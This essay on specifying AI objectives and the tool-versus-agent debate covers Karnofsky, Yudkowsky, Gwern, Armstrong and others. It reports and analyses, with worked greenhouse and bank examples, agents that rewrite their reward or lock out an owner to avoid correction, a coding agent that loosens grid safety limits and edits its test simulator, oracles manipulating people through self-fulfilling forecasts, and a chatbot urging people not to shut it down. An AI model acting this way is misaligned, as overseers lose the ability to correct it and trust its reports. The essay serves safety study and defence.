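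Learning can also invalidate the scoring function, because the part of the agent's model that represented the air may come to represent something else as the model improves. Hibbard proposed that the agent first safely learn a model of the world and of people's values, and only then start to act on it. Potapov and Rodionov object that the model can never be finished, if only because people with unknown values are still being born.

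A belief state is computed from the history of actions and observations, so it cannot contain more information than that history. Any score based on beliefs is therefore also a function of the history, and with suitable discounting it would belong to the class that Wyeth and Hutter study. A good greenhouse objective may well exist in that class, but nobody knows how to write it down for an agent whose model could take any form.

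### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent might also change the program that computes its reward. AIXI receives its reward as a finished number, but many trained agents get theirs from a reward function that runs on a nearby computer. An agent that could edit this function would have a reason to make it always return the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. The agent uses the reward function it has now to judge every future it considers. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises the sum on the left, and the modified agent maximises the one on the right:

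$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the reward function in use at that time. If the agent rewrites the reward program and lets the greenhouse go cold, the future program would assign the maximum reward, but the current program assigns no reward when applied to a prediction of a cold greenhouse.

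There are two ways to build such an agent, and the resulting agents treat the owner very differently. Suppose seven days remain, and a day of ordinary work earns 0.8 because the heater is slightly too weak. After two days, the owner will change the target from 20 °C to 18 °C. The agent could spend the first day locking her out or rewriting the program to return 1 forever, but it would earn nothing that day.

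| How the agent plans | Ordinary work | Lock the owner out | Rewrite the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds up the rewards it will receive | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| It uses the present function and foresees that its own goal will change | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| It uses the present function and plans as if its goal will never change | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The agent in the first row rewrites the program. The agent in the second row doesn't, because it expects that it would then stop heating the greenhouse. But it locks the owner out, because otherwise only two of its seven days would count by its current standard. The agent in the third row does neither. It plans as though it will still be aiming for 20 °C next week, so the owner's visit doesn't lower its estimate, and when she changes the target, it follows the new one. Everitt and colleagues don't prefer either of the last two designs in every case.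 An agent that protects its reward function also protects it from accidents, while one that ignores future changes is easier to correct.

Their results rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. Both designs need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would keep a bargain. The score must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed. The agent that foresees changes also needs the reward function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the owner's reaction. The results also assume that some working reward function exists at every step.

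Neither design prevents the agent from fooling its sensors. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function will still choose the water bath if that function takes its input from the thermometer. Everitt and colleagues propose combining the agent in the third row with a score over beliefs, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the combined agent would have no incentive for either kind of tampering. The objective could still be wrong. An agent that pursues only its present target might also burn the winter's fuel in a week, leaving none to reach the temperature its owner asks for later.

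### Learning the objective from people

A designer who can't write the objective might have the agent learn it. Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should consider many possible utility functions, weigh them by the evidence, and maximise the average:

$$\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

Here $h$ is a history, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given $h$. Potapov and Rodionov note that Dewey gave a general framework without the technical details needed to make it safe. A well-known later version is the assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. In it, a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

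Such a machine can't tamper with its objective, because the objective is a fact about the person that the machine's actions don't change. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, its only incentive to influence the person's signals is to make them more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but they mention that the machine might forcibly interrogate someone to find out what that person wants.

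Specifying what the signals mean is harder. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the owner wanting 20 °C and 25 °C. Its designer has programmed it to assume that she presses an approval button 90 per cent of the time when the greenhouse is at the temperature she wants, and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The machine tries 25 °C, and she presses the button. The probability that she wants 25 °C rises to 0.9, and after a second press to almost 0.99. But if she wants 20 °C and pressed the button because the thermometer was in the water bath and read 20, the machine now assigns a probability of almost 0.99 to the wrong temperature.

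As long as the thermometer is accurate, the hypotheses "she approves of the air" and "she approves of the reading" predict the same presses. An agent that maximises reward can resolve a similar ambiguity by covering the camera and seeing whether the reward still arrives. A value learner never observes the true utility of anything, so no experiment within the model can show which interpretation is right. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify how the person's behaviour depends on her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assume that she is approximately rational and chooses better options more often than worse ones. That assumption doesn't describe signals the machine has already corrupted.

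To avoid this, the agent could pursue the reward function its owner would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the greenhouse, the machine might predict what target its owner would have set if it had only sat by the door. It can learn to make this prediction from ordinary experience, so the designer doesn't have to specify what every signal means. But the designer has to choose a policy that is in fact harmless, and the machine may ignore a genuine correction that its owner would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such an agent should also plan as if nobody will ever change how it learns. It would then have no reason to resist its owner replacing the learning process.

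Potapov and Rodionov model their approach on how people raise children. Their agent uses rewards only at the start, to learn which states of the world are valuable, and then pursues those states. They tested it in a small simulated world containing a dangerous state that the ordinary reward did not penalise. An additional "social" reward accounted for the danger early on and then stopped, and the researchers randomly changed the ordinary rewards at the same time. The agent kept the values it had learned as an extra internal reward. They consider the results evidence that the method is feasible, but they say nobody can prove theoretically that it is safe. The simulated world also had only a short list of states, so the agent avoided the difficulty of finding them inside an arbitrary program.

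### What an incomplete objective costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when a slightly incomplete objective leads to a result that is more than slightly imperfect. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

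Suppose the greenhouse has ten units of power to divide between heating and lighting, and each is worth the square root of the units it receives. The best division is five units each, for a total value of $2\sqrt5$, or about 4.47, but the designer's objective counts only heating.

| Heating | Lighting | Designer's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
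| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The objective rises at every step while the true value falls. The early losses are small enough that someone who checked only the first change might miss them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. If any lighting were left, the robot could score higher by moving the lighting's power to heating, so it would not have finished.

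The minimum isn't always a disaster, and in the table the plants still get plenty of heat. Another of their theorems shows that losses can be unlimited if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall to a very low level. The robot will then eventually leave the person worse off than any level she names, whichever incomplete objective she chose. The first condition typically holds when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of everything else.

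"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are hard to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, total value across all four attributes rises for a while and then drops below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

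The results assume that the robot keeps optimising one fixed objective. If it could leave everything its objective doesn't mention unchanged, any gain would be real, but it would need to know what those things were. The designer could also revise the objective as the robot works. With nine units on heating and one on lighting, an objective that counted only lighting would improve matters until the split was even. The designer would then have to stop the robot or change the objective again. Revising the objective works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also depends on the robot not interfering with the revisions, and the agent in the second row of the earlier table would interfere.

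Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how much information a safe objective must contain. They study objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what the designer could expect from an agent that knows nothing. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and scores well for having few outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do anything so dangerous. A designer could forbid this plan after discovering it, but could not list every other bad plan in advance.

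Their lower bound on the information is

$$\text{bits needed}\;\ge\;\frac{D}{p}.$$

$p$ is a capable agent's largest chance of bringing about any single outcome the designer named, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. $D$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The designer has to divide by $p$ because most named outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the objective must in effect list many alternatives.

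The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and a very capable agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suggest that a single outcome of the coding agent's work could take terabytes to specify, and that the objective might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

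The bound also assumes that the designer can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. This is far from true of a greenhouse, where 20.1 °C is nearly as good as 20 °C. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the number of groups the designer has to cover could still be enormous. But they still assume that the designer can't infer anything about one group from another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against specifying unrelated preferences one at a time, but a weaker one against learning preferences that follow a pattern.

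They also prove that, under mild conditions, pursuing even a poor objective can be better than doing nothing if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Developers can keep a trained system close to its earlier behaviour or stop its training early, but either measure gives up some of what a more capable system could have achieved.

### What a proof can settle

A mathematical proof could establish that an agent maximises the objective its designers wrote, but a correct proof for the thermometer score would not keep the plants from freezing. Yudkowsky made this point in his reply to Karnofsky, writing that the burden of safety is "carried mostly by proving the right thing". He was interested in proving that an AI would keep its goals when it rewrote itself. He thought an AI with such a proof might work and one without any proof was certain to fail, but he expected most goals that look sensible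 at first glance to be fatal even if the AI kept them perfectly.

A proof also depends on its description of the machine. One reader of the exchange compared AI safety to cryptography, where an attacker can break an encryption scheme even after a hundred researchers have checked that it is secure. The security proof may treat the computer as an abstract calculator, while a real processor leaks the key through its timing or the heat it emits. A safety proof for AIXI that relied on the Cartesian boundary would have a similar weakness.

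Karnofsky thought that even the best team probably could not design a "Friendly" objective, and he put the chance of failure above 90 per cent even after expert checking. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the passage, in which he admits that he has no "tight argument" for believing the task is beyond such a team.

Yudkowsky answered that human values are complicated but finite. The brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and people want a limited number of things. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful experts would miss something. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

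That reply answers the claim that the task is impossible in principle, but a finite specification can still be too long or too subtle to get right. It could take half a megabyte or a billion terabytes, depending on how well a few human preferences predict the rest. Of Yudkowsky's conditions, a powerful agent would be least likely to satisfy the one that wrong guesses do no harm. The greenhouse owner can replace her plants and correct the objective after a bad winter only if the machine does not stop her from getting back in.

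## What separates a tool from an oracle and an agent

The greenhouse owner could correct the objective at any time if the machine had never controlled the door or the heater. It could work out the best setting and show it to her, and she would turn the dial herself. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. He thought a general intelligence that ran as a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than one that acted.

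### Two programs with the same first step

*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reproduces part of his 2012 essay, describes the tool and the agent as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter $P$, given a data set $D$. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would score well.

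Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software scores the routes but not the effects of displaying them, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone. He believed almost all software could run this way. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with their scores.

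An oracle is a system whose only outputs are answers to questions. Writers on the subject often assume that it also has a goal $G$ defined over those answers, such as making them true. The tool and the agent both calculate the action $a^*$ below, while an oracle with a goal calculates the answer $y^*$:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[P\mid a,D]\qquad\text{and}\qquad y^*=\arg\max_y \mathbb{E}[G\mid\text{the oracle answers }y,\,D].$$

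The second formula counts the effects of giving the answer. Suppose people ask whether the town's fuel depot will run dry this week. The chance is 0.3, but if the system announces a shortage, everyone will rush to fill their tanks and the chance will rise to 0.95. An oracle that maximises the probability of being right will announce a shortage, because that answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, compared with 0.7 for announcing no shortage. A tool that ignores the effect of its announcement will report that a shortage is unlikely.

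### The pseudocode

Karnofsky wrote his idea out as a program in an email of 18 May 2011, during the exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn later published. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
score = make_scoring_rule(request)
best = nothing
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
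```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand a speaker's wishes about as well as a person does. The program then goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. The last line breaks the chosen action into parts and displays what would happen at different times and under different conditions.

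Karnofsky thought only the prediction line had to do something that existing people and computers couldn't. He imagined running human prediction methods on faster hardware, with more data than anyone could read. Tallinn worried most about the same line, and Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, found unsolved problems in the other lines as well.

If the program needs more data, it can recommend collecting it rather than seeking it out itself. Karnofsky would also have allowed it a few simple, safe actions chosen in advance, such as Google queries. The program doesn't rewrite itself, but he thought developers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that ended after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

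### Why some readers denied the difference

Karnofsky distinguished the tool from two ideas of an oracle he had come across. One was an agent in a box, which has dangerous goals and is controlled by force. The other was a system with a carefully designed goal of answering questions helpfully, and he thought that goal would probably be as hard to design as a "Friendly" one.

| System | What it chooses | How it scores the options | What happens next |
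|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | An action for someone else | By the predicted result of the action | It displays the action and its reasons |
| Oracle with a goal | An answer | By the predicted result of giving the answer | It gives the answer |
| Agent | An action of its own | By the predicted result of the action | It carries out the action |
| Agent in a box | A message | By the predicted effect of the message on its goal | It sends the message, and its owners try to limit the effects |

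Before Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, he told Tallinn in May 2011 that he thought of his "Google Maps AGI" as a form of oracle. Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily separate out a class of AI without goals. An oracle might have an implicit goal of giving true answers, and almost every AI system contains parts that maximise something.

Yudkowsky had argued before 2012 that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick one of the possible answers. Karnofsky found this argument vague and objected that it ignored the example of ordinary software. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky called the tool a "planning Oracle".

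The dispute is partly about words, since a program that searches for the best plan could be called a tool or an agent. Whether the search takes account of the program's own output matters more for safety. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, one participant argued that designers would have to add this deliberately. Another replied that a general-purpose predictor might do it by default, because its answers are part of the world it predicts. Karnofsky's pseudocode leaves this open because it doesn't specify what the prediction function assumes about the program's report.

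### AIXI with only a monitor

If AIXI's only output were the picture on a monitor, it would still be an agent in a box by Karnofsky's definitions, although one reader of his exchange with Yudkowsky suggested it would be a tool. AIXI would choose each picture to maximize its expected reward. If a frightening forecast would make the owner press the reward button, AIXI would display that forecast.

A tool based on AIXI would use the equation to calculate the best action for another device, such as the greenhouse heater, and print that action with its expected reward. The calculation would assume that the heater carries out the action. A fixed routine would print the result, so the program would never compare ways of influencing the reader.

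### A user who always obeys

If the greenhouse owner follows every recommendation without checking it, the program is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because its code hasn't changed. But the effect on the greenhouse is the same as if the program controlled the heater itself. Suppose one plan in a hundred is harmful, and a careful owner notices nine out of ten of those. Out of a thousand recommendations, she would carry out one harmful plan, while an owner who always obeyed would carry out ten.

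The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies this point to Google Maps. Its directions change the traffic because so many drivers follow them. The app might recommend a side street that takes 10 minutes instead of a main road that takes 15, and send so many cars there that the side street takes 25. Engineers could fix this by having the app predict how drivers will respond to its advice. The app would then choose its advice partly for its effect on people, as an oracle with a goal does.

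### Armstrong's thought experiment

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. If it listed just two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases, people would choose the second. But Armstrong expects a much longer list, full of different ways to kill or lobotomise people, that might not include the good plans at all. The plans would also consist of steps like funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so people would depend on the tool's summary to know what they were choosing.

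Armstrong then considers a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start to carry out the plan itself. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, so the plan would fail. He concludes that the tool would produce only plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions built into the score about the people who carry out the plan. Suppose the greenhouse owner asks how to save fuel, and the tool evaluates three plans.

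| Plan | Fuel saved if she completes it | Chance that she completes it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly steal the neighbour's gas | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Steal it through a part labelled "efficiency valve" | 95 | 99% | 94 |
| Insulate the roof | 30 | 100% | 30 |

A tool that assumes she will complete any plan it scores ranks the open theft first, and she rejects it. The disguised theft comes second, so she could still choose it by mistake, but the disguise did not raise its rank. A tool that predicts whether she will complete each plan ranks the disguised theft first, because the disguise makes her more likely to carry it out. More realistic predictions can therefore make the tool more dangerous, even if nobody gave it the goal of deceiving her.

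Armstrong also points out that a tool's plans can make use of the tool itself. Plans that turn it into an agent, or bring people back for more advice, would often work better and so rank higher. He judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent, and preferred to work on oracles. A commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed a system whose reasoning people could not inspect, while Karnofsky wanted one with transparent reasoning.

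### Tallinn's loop

The "master" program that Tallinn had warned about would need very little code. The last line of the pseudocode could carry out the best action instead of reporting it, and a loop could then rerun the program with new data. In Tallinn's example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them.

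When Tallinn asked whether such a loop would be trivial to add, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded person with a working body, but he thought it would probably find a way to overpower people. He had already agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world.

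In the same email, Tallinn suggested that owners of rival systems would face pressure to cut the time their machines spend waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a system would probably win. He argued that a greedy owner would ask it for superweapons and would not want to let it loose. In his 2012 essay he added that anyone rushing to release an agent would also ignore research on how to make it friendly. He thought the right protection was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

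The loop shows that a tool's safety depends on everyone who can run it, including people who have copied it, but it doesn't show that a tool will act on its own.

### Whether tools stay tools

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AI because most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without first displaying a suggestion to the user. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program buys shares within microseconds. He thought people notice the software that shows them suggestions and forget the rest.

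One reason Gwern gives to expect agents to replace tools is that agents are more useful. People would rather be driven somewhere than be given good directions. A person in the loop also slows the process down. Suppose a machine takes 30 seconds to form a plan and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, removing the person makes the process about a hundred times faster, so the incentive to remove people grows as the machines improve.

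People can also introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", each team combines people and computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later players mainly chose among moves that the computers suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change to agents.

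Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computation. Suppose a boiler has 1,000 settings, and a valve leaks at every setting above a certain one. A system that learns from randomly chosen tests may need hundreds of them to find that setting. A system that chooses its own tests can try the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat, finding it in about ten tests. He also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving answers. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

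Gwern's argument uses a broad definition of action, which includes a neural network concentrating on part of an image or spending longer on a hard question. A system could do both and still only display its answer, so Karnofsky would call it a tool. The same is true of a program that learns Go by playing against itself and then recommends moves to a person. The argument against tools is stronger when learning requires experiments in the real world, as it does for a robot arm learning to grip. Even then, developers could let a system experiment during training and keep it from acting afterwards.

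Gwern's essay also lists a dissenting view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that AI tools for narrow tasks would win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

### The record of the prediction

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Language models were the first broad test of this view. Developers trained them to predict text from a large, fixed collection, and people mostly used the early ones to get answers. But the text included many descriptions of people pursuing goals. Gwern had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate an agent.

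In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* which side had been right. One commenter, JP Addison, thought both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". He noted that testers had to coax GPT-4 into showing even basic initiative. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to conversations in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney tried to persuade people not to shut it down.

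Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were clearly heading towards agents. He said he would consider himself very wrong if the most advanced systems five years later were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions on their own, unless people had coordinated to prevent such agents. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a copy of West's post on another forum, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

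In 2025 and 2026, developers were widely deploying language models as agents that search the web, edit files and run programs over many steps. These agents typically use a version of Tallinn's loop, in which a program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats. Kokotajlo had described what the world would look like if he were wrong, and that description stopped matching the actual world well before his deadline of April 2028.

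Gwern's prediction that people would prefer agents has held up well, but the evidence for his claim that acting makes systems more capable is mixed. Language models acquired much of their breadth by predicting fixed text, which is how a tool would learn. Developers later made them better at mathematics and programming by letting them learn from their own attempts.

Karnofsky was right that very general systems could at first work mainly by answering questions, and that the same system could also run as an agent. A person can still ask a language model for a command and decide whether to run it. But in June 2011 Karnofsky also told Tallinn that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. In 2023, a commenter on West's post pointed out that if a laboratory doesn't connect its software this way, people on the internet will quickly do it themselves.

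## Whether a tool's objective is easier to specify

Someone still has to write a tool's program, even if nobody ever connects the tool to anything that acts. Karnofsky's version was only a few lines long, and Yudkowsky counted four parts in it that he called "magical", his term for any component whose workings nobody has yet described. These parts had to understand the request, predict consequences, search for a plan and explain the plan to the user.

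Yudkowsky thought that tools and agents are much more alike on the inside than they look from the outside. He thought the skills needed to build one would carry over to the other, just as someone who optimises sales for an orange company could do the same for a banana company. He agreed that a tool that never rewrites itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, but he regarded those as only one part of the work.

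### The four unexplained parts

Taking away a program's power to act does little to make its objective easier to specify. Suppose a town treasurer asks for the cheapest way to protect the town's savings. The program needs a rule for scoring outcomes, including whether a plan that ruins the next town is acceptable, and an agent would need the same rule. A mistake in the rule is less harmful in a tool, because the treasurer can read the plan and reword her request if she sees what it would do to the next town, but this works only if the tool's report mentions that effect.

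Prediction is also no easier for a tool than for an agent, since both have to work out what would happen if someone carried out a given action. It may even be harder for the tool, because it can't run experiments and has to rely on people to collect data.

The search is just as large for a tool as for an agent. Karnofsky's program tries every action on a list, but there are 10²⁰ possible ten-step plans with 100 options at each step. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Route planners avoid this by ignoring most routes, and some methods guarantee a route within a known factor of the best one. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for plans in general. The result therefore depends partly on which plans the search tends to generate, even if the scoring rule is correct.

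Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show that search can be hard even when prediction is perfect. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do. Yet by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People can't find such solutions by thought alone, so they had to study the puzzle's structure and write software. A tool that plans better than people would probably also have to do original research and write its own programs. One commenter thought such a system would be much more effective than a chess program with a fixed search method, and potentially much riskier. Running a program it has just written is already a kind of action, even if it affects only the tool's own computer.

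Explaining the plan to a person is the one thing a tool has to do that an agent doesn't, since an agent can carry out a plan that nobody understands. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a pawn move. The full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

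### An objective for the explanation

Karnofsky wanted a fixed routine to write the report, so that nothing in the program would choose words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps can work like this because its designers knew in advance that drivers care about time, distance and turns, but the designers of a general planner don't know what the next question will be about.

Every plan has a huge number of consequences, and a tool's report can mention only a few. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two plans to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music might leave this out. It might also recommend a plan to free up computer storage without mentioning that the plan overwrites everyone's recordings. A list of every changed file would include the recordings, but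 among so many trivial changes that the user could miss them. A rule for choosing which effects to mention therefore partly describes what the user cares about.

Users who have to take a dozen answers on trust might ask for plans they can understand. The tool would then have to select its reports by their effect on the reader, and the designer would have to specify which effect. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the disease is incurable and death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost. A participant in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* explained that the tool could give this answer just by looking for answers that are technically correct and cheap, even if the suicide itself did not count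 in the answer's favour.

The same difficulty arises with a simple forecast. Suppose people ask a widely trusted tool whether a bank will fail this month. As with the fuel depot, predicting failure makes it more likely, because savers will rush to withdraw their money. The table compares four reports the tool could give and shows how satisfied the bank's director would be with each.

| Report | Chance that the report is true | Chance that the bank survives | Director's rating |
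|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will fail. | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 out of 10 |
| The bank will survive. | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6 out of 10 |
| The bank cannot possibly fail. | 0 | 0.96 | 8 out of 10 |
| The bank will survive because its director is a genius. | 0.05 | 0.92 | 10 out of 10 |

A tool that maximises accuracy ruins the bank by announcing that it will fail. A tool that maximises the chance of a good outcome gives false reassurance, and one that maximises the user's satisfaction flatters the director. None of these objectives leads the tool to give the plain forecast in the second row.

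Adding the first two columns would select it here. But the designer would then have to choose weights that set how much accuracy to give up for a better outcome, and that work for every question the tool might receive. The same weights might favour a lie if it could save a much shakier bank.

### Answering as if nobody will read

Armstrong, who preferred to work on oracles, later helped design one with no incentive to cause a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random times, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle based on the answer's accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

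The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),\qquad\text{for example with}\quad S(F,o)=-(F-o)^2 .$$

$I_E$ is 1 if the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity people want to know, and $o$ is the answer. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence $F$ gets the best expected score by reporting its true expected value. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of $F$ if the answer stays hidden.

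If the bank would fail with probability 0.1 when nobody reads a forecast, "survival" now beats "failure" by 0.9 to 0.1. An oracle that gives a number would report a 0.1 chance of failure. Making erasures rare doesn't change which answer is best. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the expected rewards for "survival" and "failure" are 0.009 and 0.001, still in the same proportion.

The scoring rule would not be enough without the erasures, because it rewards certainty, and an oracle that can influence the bank can make the outcome more certain by causing the bank to fail. An oracle that predicted a 0.98 chance of failure, and thereby made failure that likely, would have an expected squared error of about 0.02. An accurate forecast of 0.08 would have an expected squared error of about 0.07.

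Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, some answer would eventually lead people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because people can read an answer only when it can no longer earn a reward.

They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, which nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody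 saw a forecast. For the same company, an oracle trained to make its public forecasts accurate could announce 10.5, and the company would earn exactly that.

This design loses some answers and learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, collecting 1,000 scores takes about 100,000 questions. When an answer is hidden, people also must not ask another oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would be making predictions about a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. If it also predicted that the second oracle would announce that the bank would fail, it would do best by predicting failure too.

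The automatic system must be able to check the answer without human judgement, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that system. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The design can't handle a question like "What will happen if I follow the advice you are about to give?", because nobody follows advice they haven't seen. It also can't forecast events that depend on the forecast becoming public. The erasures must also be random. If most of them happened during power cuts, the oracle would predict what happens to the bank in a power cut.

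An honest answer can still do harm. If the bank had a 0.6 chance of failing with no forecast, the oracle would announce failure and cause a run that raised the chance to 0.98. For many other risks, people need this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future danger should lead people to prevent it. It proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses to choose its answer. People could then read every answer, but they would have to trust the system's model of what would happen without the answer.

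Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" probably can't persuade anyone to release it, but the limit doesn't prevent the bank's failure, because people read every answer and predicting failure is still more accurate. Splitting a question between several oracles can also get around the limit. Two oracles with 32 safe messages each can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

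The low-bandwidth design can answer some questions that the counterfactual one can't. For example, to find a promising research project, people could fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its project does.

### The exchange about AIXI

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested how AIXI could serve as a tool. A program would use Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, and a fixed routine would print it in readable form. Other fixed routines would use AIXI's probabilities to answer questions about what the policy would do. If the policy looked destructive, the designers would adjust the program, for example by changing the objective, and run it again. Once the policy looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had repeatedly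 produced good results.

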